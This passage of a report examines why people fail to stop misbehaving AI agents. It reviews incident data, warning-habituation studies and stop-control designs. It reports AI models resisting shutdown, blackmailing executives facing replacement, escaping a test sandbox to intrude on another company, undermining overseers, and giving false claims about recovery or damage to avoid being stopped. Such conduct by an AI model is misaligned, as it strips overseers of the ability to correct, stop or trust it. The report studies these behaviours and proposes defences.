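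The unused stops are most directly relevant to operators' habits. Among incidents that nobody stopped, a stop was available in 57 per cent of those involving agentic systems and 64 per cent of those involving assistive ones, compared with 26 per cent of the rest. So when an agentic system did harm and nobody stopped it, someone usually had a stop and didn't use it. But Perez counts a stop as available if anyone could have activated it, including a regulator with the legal power to do so. The 47 incidents therefore did not necessarily all involve an operator who had a stop button within reach.

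Perez asked what would have been needed to provide a stop in the 632 incidents where one was possible but missing. In 506 of them, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use them or make somebody else use them. In the other 126, somebody would have had to build the technology. Missing technology was the more common problem for agentic systems, accounting for 30 of the 35 incidents. Of those 30, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents.

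The split between legal and technical gaps depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez counted harm from deepfakes and other generated content on online platforms as a legal gap, although platforms have no reliable technology for screening such content in advance. A reader who gives that limitation more weight would count many of the cases as technical gaps.

### What the 80 per cent figure leaves out

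Most of the 241 stops were decisions by institutions, such as a company withdrawing a product, a regulator suspending a permit or a court issuing an order. Only 32 were automatic or built-in technical stops that worked in real time. None of Perez's categories is specifically for a user who interrupts an agent, so the figures don't establish that operators fail to stop a misbehaving agent four times out of five.

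Even the definition of a stop is hard to apply consistently. A security robot at a shopping mall knocked into a small child in 2016, and the mall withdrew its robots within days. Perez does not count this as a stop, because the harm was already complete. But Perez does count Uber's decision to suspend its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian. Both decisions prevented future harm without interrupting the accident that prompted them.

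The two models' answers matched in about 80 per cent of incidents on what stopped the system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, mostly difficult or serious ones, and changed the coding in five. The classification of autonomy was among the least reliable, so the figures in the table's lower rows need particular caution. The overall result is more robust, since resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the share without a stop from 80 to about 86 per cent.

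Reporting bias is a larger problem, and better coding can't fix it. Suppose agents begin to do something harmful in 1,000 cases. Operators stop the agent before any damage in 900 of them, and nobody reports those cases. They stop it late in another 20 and never stop it in the remaining 80. If those last 100 cases all become public, the database will show that nobody stopped the agent in 80 per cent of incidents, although the true figure is 8 per cent of all cases. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of near misses but does not label them consistently, and a stop that prevents harm is unlikely to make the news.

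The database is also skewed towards recent and conspicuous harms. Half of its incidents date from 2024 or later, and public harms such as deepfakes are more likely to enter it than less visible failures inside a company. Only about a tenth of the incidents Perez analysed involved agentic systems, and two-thirds of those involved physical harm. The 31.7 per cent stop rate is therefore largely based on machines such as cars and robots, and is weak evidence of how often an operator would stop an agent doing something like migrating customer records.

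### Models that resist a stop

Perez found only two of the 1,213 incidents in which a system resisted an attempt to stop or correct it. In 2022, a driverless taxi made by Cruise pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting an unrelated political topic into its answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Perez does not say that either system warned anyone that stopping it would cause damage.

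A more serious case happened after the period the data covers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped their restricted environment, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face treated the agents as intruders, so it did not have to decide, as an operator would, whether to trust a useful system that objects to being interrupted.

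Resistance to shutdown is easier to produce in tests. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs so that they could finish a task, and some did so even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In a simulated company, leading models that faced replacement tried to blackmail the executive responsible in 79 to 96 per cent of runs.

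Blackmail is the test behaviour most like a damage claim, since the model warns a person that going ahead with the shutdown will cause harm. But a blackmailer threatens to cause the harm itself, while an agent's warning such as "Do not interrupt: data may be lost" presents the harm as a technical consequence of stopping. An operator who recognised the threat as hostile might still accept the technical warning as help. The executive in the test was also fictional, so the results show what models wrote, not whether a real person would have given in.

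The high rates came from situations that researchers designed to put models under pressure. Perez reports that in realistic scenarios without such pressure, models resisted shutdown in roughly 16 per cent of tests, one of the lowest rates among the kinds of misbehaviour measured. Newer models may also behave better. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that recent Claude models blackmail at or close to zero per cent on the original test. That is encouraging but hard to interpret, because models often suspect that they are being tested. In the original study, Claude attempted blackmail much more often when it reasoned that the situation was real.

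Habit matters in these tests too. Perez describes exercises in which models undermined the people supposed to oversee them. They succeeded as much because the evaluators became inattentive and trusting as because the models were skilful. A model may therefore not need a persuasive damage claim if its operator has stopped checking its work.

None of the deployed agents in these cases avoided being stopped by falsely claiming that stopping would cause damage. The Replit agent's false statement about recovery comes closest. This is only weak evidence that such claims are rare, because a successful one would be hard to see in incident data. If an operator believed the warning and waited, Perez's coding would probably show only that a stop was available and nobody used it. The 47 unstopped agentic incidents in that category are a sensible place to look for such claims, if anyone kept the messages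 the operators saw.

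## Safeguards for the messages people see

A company can change an agent's messages faster than the habits of the people who read them. Researchers have tested several changes to ordinary security warnings, mainly to see whether people keep noticing the warnings. Most changes meant for AI agents are still proposals, including those that would help an operator judge a claim that stopping the agent will cause damage.

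### Designs that hold attention

One way to slow habituation is to keep changing how a warning looks. At the end of the three-week phone experiment, students who saw changing warnings rejected 76 per cent of risky apps, compared with 55 per cent for those whose warnings stayed the same. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues found in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* that changing warnings also kept their advantage through five days of brain scans and eye tracking. Neither study shows whether the advantage lasts through months of use. A drawback for agents is that operators can't learn to recognise a genuine alarm by its look if the look keeps changing, so they could more easily mistake text the agent wrote for an alarm.

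Designers can also make people attend to the most important part of a dialog before they can take the risky option. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested several ways to do this. In one design, people had to retype the key field, and in another they had to swipe the mouse cursor across it. A third drew a yellow highlight towards the field and disabled the risky button for five seconds. People could always refuse immediately.

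In the first experiment, 2,277 people reviewing online games saw what looked like a Windows request to install software. The publisher was either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft". With an ordinary dialog, 63 per cent installed the genuine program and 61 per cent the suspicious one, so the misspelling made almost no difference. With the five-second delay, 60 per cent installed the genuine program and 31 per cent the suspicious one. Retyping had similar results, at 60 and 32 per cent.

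Just printing the publisher's name in yellow on black did nearly as well, with 39 per cent installing the suspicious program, but these people were seeing the design for the first time. In the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people dismissed the same dialog many times before its text changed, only 15 per cent of those with yellow text responded to the change immediately, about the same as the 14 per cent with an ordinary dialog. The designs that blocked the button did much better, with immediate response rates ranging from 44 per cent for highlight and swipe combined to 74 per cent for retyping. A company that tests a new warning only on people who have never seen it could easily choose one that soon stops working.

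A year later, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues studied durability again in *Harder to Ignore?* and reported that the two designs that forced people to interact with the key field appeared resistant to habituation. In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated the test of the swipe design with the same software and got a weaker result. The table shows the share of people who responded to the changed field at once.

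| Dialogs seen before the change | Ordinary, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

After 20 dialogs, swiping still more than doubled the share of people who noticed. But in the rerun, that share had fallen by about a third from its starting level, a drop that chance would rarely produce. Swiping seems to slow habituation but not prevent it.

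Swiping also takes time. After 20 dialogs, people in the rerun spent a median of 4.7 seconds on each one with the swipe and 2.0 seconds without it. At that rate, an operator who answers 200 permission prompts a day would lose about nine minutes. Retyping takes longer, and Busse and colleagues note that, unlike swiping, it did not get faster with practice in the 2014 experiment.

Busse and colleagues also ran a version with 1,236 people, many of whom earned a small bonus for each properly signed message they accepted and lost the whole bonus if they accepted a suspicious one. Having a bonus at stake lowered the rate of wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points. Swiping lowered it by about 18 points among people who had first seen 20 dialogs, but made little difference among those who had seen only one or three. Answering dialogs was still the participants' main task, but it rarely is an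 operator's.

Longer delays may not help. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested a dialog in a game that requested access to the user's files. With an ordinary dialog, 51 per cent of people agreed, compared with 27 per cent with a five-second delay and 19 per cent with a ten-second delay. But agreement to a harmless request also fell, from 57 per cent to 36 and then 24. The extra five seconds apparently discouraged people from agreeing without making them more discerning, although each group with a delay had fewer than 40 people. Operators who find a prompt too tiresome can switch it off, and many users of coding agents already have.

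All of these designs slow down the risky choice but not the safe one. In a permission prompt, the risky choice is usually to approve, so the designs work fairly well there too. Once a database migration is running, the risky choice may be to do nothing, which involves no click that a design could slow down. Adding a delay to the stop control would make matters worse. Forcing people to read a message is useful only if the message is true. An operator who has to retype "data may be lost" might be more likely to believe it, even if it is false.

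### Blocking people and choosing the moment

A warning can also stop the user's work until they respond. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) had 60 people buy cheap items online, then sent them fake Amazon and eBay emails that linked to imitation login pages.

| Warning | People | Entered personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, blocks the page | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, blocks the page | 20 | 9 |
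| Internet Explorer, small box beside the login form | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The small box worked no better than no warning. It could take five seconds to appear, and if people had started typing by then, their keystrokes closed it. Six of the ten people missed it at least once for this reason.

Blocking the page wasn't enough either, since almost half of the people with Internet Explorer's version got past it and gave their details away. Half of that group said they recognised the warning, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Internet Explorer used a similar page for expired security certificates, and people had learned to ignore it. Egelman and colleagues conclude that very serious warnings should look different from minor ones. People used the browser they already had, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

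Two of the Internet Explorer users never read the warning. They closed the window and clicked the link again four or five times before giving up, convinced that the website was broken. The warning still protected them because it blocked the site unless they chose to continue. An interface for agents can likewise treat no answer as a refusal before an action begins. During a migration, it is not obvious how to interpret no answer safely.

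The timing of a warning can matter as much as its design. In the Chrome experiment described earlier, people ignored about 36 per cent of messages that appeared between tasks and 80 per cent of those that interrupted one. But an urgent alarm can't be delayed until a pause, so it needs a design that gets attention in some other way.

### Sending fewer messages

Engineers at refineries and power stations have dealt with excessive alarms for decades. Two widely used documents, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191, treat an alarm as a signal that needs a timely response from the operator. If the operator has nothing to do, the signal shouldn't be an alarm. For each alarm that remains, engineers record the likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it and the correct response. Under these rules, "Migrating table 14 of 30" wouldn't be an alarm, and neither would "data may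 be lost" unless somebody could state which data and what the operator should do.

Both documents describe an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as manageable for one person. The monitor in the earlier worked example raised 5,090 alarms per 100,000 actions. At one every ten minutes, those alarms would fill 106 eight-hour shifts, but an agent could take 100,000 actions in much less time. Even at the recommended rate, an operator would spend half their time checking alarms if each check took five minutes. These limits come from engineering experience with plant operators, and nobody has established the right number for people who supervise agents.

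In *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (2014), Whalen and colleagues describe a ward at Boston Medical Center that changed its default heart-rate limits and required nurses to act on each alarm that still sounded. Audible alarms fell by 89 per cent, and the hospital found no harm from missed events. The study compared one ward before and after the change, so it is better evidence that hospitals can remove most alarms than that nurses respond better to the rest.

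*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists reviewing an agent's plans before execution and flagging irreversible actions among the ways to go beyond simple approval or rejection. People seem to engage with plans, since Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of them. But approving a plan protects the operator only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Hossain and colleagues describe work on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved. The program would therefore have to compare each action with the approved plan and ask the operator again when they differ.

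Asking people only about irreversible actions leaves them more time to consider each one. The fullest prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took people 33 seconds to answer. At that rate, 200 prompts a day would take 110 minutes, while ten would take less than six. Salerno and colleagues suggest a smaller change, showing in the prompt whether the user could recover from the action.

In either case, someone or something has to decide which actions are irreversible. Deleting a table, for example, is reversible only if yesterday's backup works. If the agent decides, and mistakes an irreversible action for a reversible one, the operator won't see the prompt they most need. No experiment appears to have tested prompts limited to irreversible actions, and the nearest evidence is discouraging. In Yan's study, people who saw 10 prompts blocked no more harmful actions than people who saw 18.

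### Marking what the agent wrote

The remaining safeguards address messages that an operator might wrongly believe. The simplest is to show where each statement came from. The interface could show everything the model wrote in one area, labeled "Written by the agent, not checked", and facts that ordinary software has read from the database in another. The program around the agent would have to draw both areas, because the model could otherwise label its own text "Checked".

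Labels would matter more if agents learned to write in ways that win approval. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could happen when developers use approvals as a training signal. A tired operator approves confident, easily skimmed summaries, and training then rewards the model for writing more of them. The concern is theoretical, and Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether an agent's style shifts as its users tire.

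Nobody appears to have tested source labels with operators, but similar labels on websites have worked poorly. Egelman and colleagues describe a banking system that displayed a picture the customer had chosen, as proof that the site was genuine. When the picture was missing, 92 per cent of participants in one study still logged in. Browsers also showed a green address bar with the company's name for sites that had passed extra checks, but another study found that it did not make people less likely to fall for fake sites.

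People seem particularly bad at noticing when a sign of safety is missing, so an interface should label unchecked text as well as checked facts. But a label that appears on every message will become routine. It could also falsely reassure people, as the green ticks did in the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

### Checking a damage claim before showing it

Labeling a damage claim as unverified doesn't help the operator decide whether it is true, but the program could check. When the agent makes a claim about the migration, the program would briefly hold it back and query the database to find out whether the changes belong to one open transaction, which tables the agent has already committed and whether a recent backup exists. It would then show the operator what stopping the agent would do. If it found that the database would undo all the changes, it would replace the claim.

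Even an imperfect check could make a large difference. Suppose half of an agent's damage claims are true, and the check removes 90 per cent of the false ones and 5 per cent of the true ones. Out of 100 claims, an average of 47.5 true ones and 5 false ones would remain, so about 90 per cent of the claims the operator saw would be true. The operator who carried over an estimate of 0.9 from ordinary software would then be right. However, the remaining false claims would be more dangerous, because operators would have good reason to believe them.

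The check also has limits. A database check can show the database's transactions but not the emails or scheduled jobs that the agent has started elsewhere. If the agent is still working, the result may be out of date ten seconds later. Engineers have to write a check for each kind of system, while a model can generate claims about any of them. The check must also be quick, because a faulty agent continues to damage records while the check runs.

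This proposal also appears to be untested with people. The closest support comes from Hossain and colleagues, whose participants approved far fewer improper requests when the prompt stated the consequence. But those prompts came before an action and gave reasons to refuse it. A checked damage claim may give a good reason to wait, so researchers would need to test whether operators wait when they should, as well as whether they stop.

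### Keeping urgency for the monitor

People stop heeding red text, sounds and words such as "critical" if an agent can use them for anything. An interface could reserve these signals for an independent monitor and show everything the agent writes in plain type. The experiments on generalisation and on Internet Explorer's warnings both support keeping serious messages visually distinct, but neither involved an agent. No published test appears to have reserved urgent signals for a monitor.

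The program can control colour and sound far more easily than wording. An agent could still write "stop now and you will lose everything" in small grey letters. That warning might also be true, and plain type would make it easier to miss. One remedy is to let the agent ask the monitor to check a danger, and have the monitor sound the alarm if it confirms the danger. This works only if the monitor is reasonably accurate. If 98 per cent of its alarms are false, as in the earlier example, operators will soon learn to ignore the reserved signals as well.

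### A second model that flags persuasion

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent-related safeguard directly with people. Each of the 120 participants made decisions in four conversations with an AI model. In two of them, the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate. For some participants, a second model called a warden read the conversation after every message and either stayed silent or sent them private advice. The warden couldn't block anything or see the other model's private reasoning.

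The manipulative model got its way 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent with one, even though the warden was the weaker model. In the scenario most relevant to operators, a coding agent tried to get access to the user's entire home folder, and the warden cut its success rate by 39 percentage points. The reduction in the hiring scenario was 19 points and might have been due to chance.

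The warden also made people more suspicious of honest models, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. This effect could outweigh the benefit when manipulation is rare. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, then per 1,000 conversations the warden would prevent about 0.35 manipulations and change the outcome of about 86 honest conversations, or roughly 245 for each manipulation prevented. Not all of those changes would be harmful. In the file scenario, people who became cautious mostly offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading only the files the agent needed.

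No scenario included a claim that stopping the model would cause damage. A warden might notice an agent that keeps giving new reasons why the operator mustn't interrupt it. But a false claim of damage can be an honest mistake without manipulative wording, and a warden that reads only the conversation can't tell whether the database would undo the changes. The warden would complement a check of the database, not replace it.

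How the flag appears probably matters. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension for two weeks. The extension used a model, by default from a different company than the chatbot's, to check each reply for problems such as overconfidence or false claims about what the chatbot had done. If it found one, a small label appeared under the reply, and users could click it for details. Nearly all the users said they had become more aware of the risks, but their behaviour did not necessarily change noticeably. The warden's advice arrived just before people had to reply, while the label was easy to ignore. The contrast is similar to the one between the two kinds of phishing warning. But the studies differ in many other ways. For example, the chatbot users had no particular decision to get right.

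### Planting test prompts

A company can't tell from approval rates whether its operators still read what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, or "canaries", in an agent's output to see whether the operator catches them. An operator who misses several might take a break, move to other work or get more training. Anthropic's trial with planted commands showed that the method can reveal inattention across a large group, but it didn't test whether regular planting keeps people alert.

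Measuring one person takes much longer. An operator who catches 10 of 20 planted errors might have a true rate anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. At one planted error a day, even that rough estimate would take a month of work. The company would also have to count how often the operator refuses harmless requests, or someone who refuses everything unusual would get a perfect score. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to improve their scores instead of their oversight.

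Planted messages might be more valuable for damage claims than for commands, because operators who obey a damage claim never find out whether it was true. The agent could display a false claim in a practice copy of the database, and the operator would learn afterwards whether stopping would have done any harm. Both earlier evidence and Busse and colleagues' experiment suggest that such feedback works. Students were much less likely to believe a misleading assistant after learning that its answers were wrong, and people who lost more money through their first mistake were slightly more careful afterwards.

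The mix of true and false claims has to be realistic. If nearly every planted claim is false, operators will learn to stop the agent whatever it says, and will eventually mistake a true warning for another test.

### Rewriting "Do not interrupt"

These proposals can be combined in the message from the opening example. The agent originally wrote "Do not interrupt: data may be lost", without giving a source, the amount of data at risk or any sign of whether anyone had checked. The table shows what a program could display instead, depending on what it finds in the database.

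| What the program finds | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| All changes are in one transaction | "Database check, 14:32: if you stop now, the database will undo the migration. You will lose about 25 minutes of work." |
| The agent has committed 13 tables | "Database check, 14:32: 13 of 30 tables have moved. If you stop now, the sales program cannot read customer records until you run the restore script (about 40 minutes)." |
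| The check fails | "Not checked: the agent advises against stopping. The program could not find out what a stop would do." |

If the monitor has detected the odd totals, an alarm such as "New customer table has 212 fewer rows than the old one" would appear above this message in the reserved colour. The operator could then compare the harm of stopping with the harm of carrying on. In the single-transaction case, stopping is clearly right if the missing rows are a real concern. With 13 tables committed, the operator must weigh 40 minutes without a sales program against the records that the agent may still spoil. The stop control itself would handle pausing or undoing the work.

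The new messages are longer than the old one, and an operator in a hurry may read only the first few words. No one has tested them. The experiment proposed earlier, in which people supervise a faulty migration, could include a fourth group that sees the new messages. They would be an improvement only if that group stopped the agent more often when stopping would do little harm and still waited when stopping would do serious damage.

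## Safeguards for the stop control

Better messages help an operator judge whether a damage claim is true, but a better stop control can reduce the damage itself, which makes the claim's truth matter much less. With the earlier figures for the migration, an operator who thinks the damage claim is 90 per cent likely to be true should stop the agent only if the chance that it is doing harm is above 46 per cent. For an operator who thinks the claim is 10 per cent likely to be true, the threshold is 6 per cent. If the database undoes unfinished work, so that a stop does at most $500 of damage instead of $10,000, those thresholds fall to about 3 per cent and 1 per cent. Both operators should then stop the agent when they see a few odd totals, even though they have learned to treat warnings very differently.

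A stop that does little damage also lets operators test damage claims, which they can't do by obeying them.

### Emergency stops and stop categories

Two international machinery standards are useful models. ISO 13850 covers emergency stops. In the passages Perez quotes, it requires that a single human action be enough to start the stop and that the stop override all other functions. IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Neither standard was written for AI agents, so the last column of this table is an analogy.

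| Category | What the machine does | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once | The surrounding program kills the agent's process |
| 1 | Stops under control, then loses power | The program finishes or reverses the current transaction, then kills the process |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps power | The program pauses the agent and keeps its state, so that it can continue |

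A category 0 stop is the simplest but not always the safest. A heavy blade can spin for longer after a power cut than if the motor brakes it first. Similarly, if an agent has updated only one of two databases, killing its process can leave them inconsistent. A category 1 stop would deal with the second database before ending the process.

The surrounding program should carry out the controlled stop rather than leave it to the agent, since the operator is stopping the agent because its work looks wrong. If the stop isn't finished within a set time, the program should kill the process. If the operator suspects bad data, the program should also reverse the current transaction, since finishing it would save that data.

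ISO 13850 allows only stop categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. Both end with power removed from the machine's actuators, because a machine that still has power could move again. Similarly, a paused agent that still has the database password could write to the database again. A pause is a good first response to odd totals, but the operator also needs a stop that revokes the agent's access.

A stopped system also has to stay stopped. In July 2013, a crude oil train was parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Perez notes that regulators responded with rules for securing stopped trains.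 Many servers automatically restart programs that exit, so a stop control for agents has to block restarts and cancel scheduled jobs as well as end the process.

### What undo can and cannot reverse

When undoing an agent's work, a program can always restore the agent's context by cutting off the later text, but it can restore the outside world only in part, according to *Revisable by Design* (2026). *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that removing steps from the conversation reverses neither a change to a file nor a request to another service. An operator who clicks "undo" and sees the agent's last messages disappear could easily assume, wrongly, that the customer records it changed have been restored too.

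Checkpoints, which are saved copies of a system's state, can restore files and databases that the company controls. But restoring last night's copy of a customer database also deletes this morning's orders, unless the company recorded them separately.

When a checkpoint can't reverse an action, a program may be able to take a compensating action, such as refunding a payment. Database engineers call a series of steps with matching compensating actions a saga. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply this idea to agents. SagaLLM generates the compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate "undo agent" to reverse. A language model writes SagaLLM's compensating actions, so a single mistake about the database could make both an action and its compensating action wrong.

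*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. Its proposed design sorts actions in advance by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. Another approach is to delay such actions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which a program held external actions in a buffer until it had checked them, which reduced irreversible mistakes. A company could hold all emails to customers in this way until the migration had passed its checks.

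Restoring a checkpoint can cause new harm. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. If the program restores a checkpoint from before the payment, the agent may send the payment again with a new reference number. The bank treats this as a separate payment, and Bob gets $1,000. *ACRFence* examined 12 major agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed an action would happen only once. It proposes recording irreversible actions and checking that record after every restore.

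Tools for undoing an agent's work are still immature. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers and finds that reversing external effects is rarer still. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists several newer tools, most tested in experiments or as prototypes, but all depend on what outside services allow. For now, a company can make stopping an agent reasonably safe for work inside its own databases, but much less safe for payments, messages and orders that have already gone out.

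### How well agents continue after an interruption

Operators may also hesitate to interrupt an agent because they expect it to lose its place in the task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 165 web tasks, such as shopping and finding routes. About 60 per cent of the way through, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. The researchers compared each run with one in which the agent never got the update.

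When the update added a requirement, the agents took almost the same number of actions as without it. The average change ranged from one fewer to 0.8 more, on tasks that took 11 to 15 actions. The agents wrote 3 to 44 per cent more text, depending on the model. Most of the agents that recovered did so within about ten actions.

| Result without the update | Runs | Succeeded with the update | Failed with the update |
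|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 105 | 85 | 20 |
| Failed | 885 | 271 | 614 |

Interruptions turned success into failure in 20 runs, which is 2 per cent of all runs but 19 per cent of those that would otherwise have succeeded. Zou and colleagues call this outcome rare, but the 19 per cent figure is more relevant to an operator who interrupts an agent that is working well. Some of the 20 runs may have failed by chance, since an agent can give different results on the same task.

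After an interruption, an operator should check that the agent has acted on the new instruction. In one case, a user changed the starting point while an agent was comparing walking and driving times. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the form, so its answer was wrong. Similarly, an agent that agrees to skip a damaged table might keep using a list that still includes it.

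The results suggest that redirecting an agent causes little disruption, though they don't measure how disruptive a full stop is, because the agents received new information but never had to shut down, restart or repair anything. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may recover better.

### Smaller interventions

People may leave faulty systems running partly because stopping them is expensive and restarting them is slow. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that people tend to avoid emergency stops for these reasons, and let the process continue or find a way around it. For example, some truck drivers switch off an automatic braking system when it reacts to cars joining the motorway, then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann suggests a button that suspends the system for a short time instead.

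This suggestion is part of a wider proposal for temporary interventions that change what a system does without shutting it down. The proposal has six levels, ordered by how much planning they require. The examples apply each level to the migration.

| Level | Intervention | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause and resume | Hold the agent before the next table |
| 2 | Take over in detail for a while | Copy one table by hand |
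| 3 | Change data or rules for the current task | Leave out records with no postcode |
| 4 | Change something to see what happens | Try a different date format on 100 records |
| 5 | Change what happens in a future period | Block all writes during tomorrow's sale |
| 6 | Allow for effects on other processes | Delay the migration and the billing run that needs it |

Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions but did not test them. An operator who suspects harm probably needs level 1 most, because it takes the least thought and gives them time to choose among the others. A long menu at that moment could slow them down.

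Herrmann's interventions are temporary by definition, and the system may resume by itself after a set time. Automatic resumption makes sense for a truck's brakes, which protect people when they are on. It would be dangerous for a faulty migration, because an operator still checking the totals might not notice that the agent had resumed. A paused agent should wait until the operator tells it to continue.

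### A stop that does not depend on the agent

A stop that works only if the model obeys it is unreliable. Perez describes an experiment in which most models became more likely to resist shutdown when researchers moved the instruction to allow it from the user's message to the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Other agents obey too readily. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. The program that runs the model should therefore check who requested the stop and carry it out itself.

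The agent must also have no permission to change that program. In 2017, investigators found malicious software in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers responsible for shutting the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown.

Perez identifies six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the chips inside them and the power supply. None is enough alone. If the model stops, tools may still carry out instructions it has already sent. If one tool stops responding, the agent may try another. Cutting the power can destroy the logs that show what went wrong. For the migration, the most useful place to stop the agent is the connection to the database, because every change to the records has to pass through it.

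Operators also need to be able to reach the control from wherever they are. The owner of the OpenClaw agent had to run to another computer to stop it. A stop button on a phone should send its command directly to the program that runs the model, so that stopping the agent doesn't depend on the model reading the command.

A phone can lose its signal, though. British railways once placed small explosive charges on the track to warn drivers of a stopped train ahead. Under an 1898 rule that Perez quotes, a driver who heard the explosion but saw no further signal had to treat the absence as a danger signal. An agent's program could similarly pause the agent whenever it loses contact with the operator or the independent monitor.

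The control should also confirm immediately that it has received the command. In 2013, passengers on a London Underground train pulled the alarm when their carriage filled with smoke. The alarm worked, but nobody told them so, and about 13 people climbed out onto the track. An operator who presses "stop" and sees nothing happen may try other things, perhaps including some that make the damage worse.

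### Needless and harmful stops

If stopping is easy, people will sometimes stop systems for no good reason. Greater Anglia, an English train company, counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and make people fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them.

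Making the control harder to find or use would also delay the people who need it, so it is usually better to make each needless stop cheaper. If stopping the migration costs at most $700 and a justified stop saves $20,000, the company saves money overall as long as at least 1 stop in 28 is justified. But even cheap stops add up, and an anxious operator who pauses the agent every few minutes might never let it finish.

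When a passenger pulls a train's alarm at a platform, the brakes apply. Between stations, the alarm alerts the driver, who can continue to a place where people can get off safely. A company could adopt a similar compromise by letting any employee pause an agent at the next safe point but allowing only the responsible operator to shut it down immediately. The wait for a safe point would have to be short, because the agent may be damaging records in the meantime.

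The objection is strongest when no design can make stopping safe. If an agent controls a chemical process or a power supply, a needless stop could endanger people, and a claim that stopping will cause damage may well be true. California's rules for oil refineries let any employee recommend a shutdown for safety reasons, while the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one. This protects against rash stops, but an employee who sees a danger has to persuade the operator.

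### Legal and policy duties

The European Union has the best-known legal requirement for a stop control. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Operators need both the means to stop the system and enough awareness of the bias to question warnings against stopping it.

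These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The law firm Garrigues gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. National Law Review adds that the first group includes credit assessment and critical infrastructure. An agent that moves ordinary customer records would probably fall outside both groups.

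Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, one Californian law, one Vietnamese law, and two each from China and South Korea. Only the EU AI Act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws cover stopping a system that is already running. The other four mainly cover stopping a service or a customer's right to use it. The 40 include 13 American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting those as one would raise the share with binding requirements to 7 out of 28. Perez also found that even these seven omit important details, such as how several companies should coordinate a stop and when the system may start again.

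The Singapore Consensus also calls for agents to be interruptible, and is more specific but not binding. It makes whoever controls the environment where an agent runs responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects. For the migration, that would usually be the company or its cloud provider.

None of these rules deals directly with a false damage claim. The closest are chatbot laws in Georgia, Connecticut and Washington, which forbid operators from making statements designed to discourage a user from taking a break. A similar rule for agents could cover a product built to frighten people out of stopping it, but the word "designed" would probably exclude a model that had misread the database.

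### The control in the migration example

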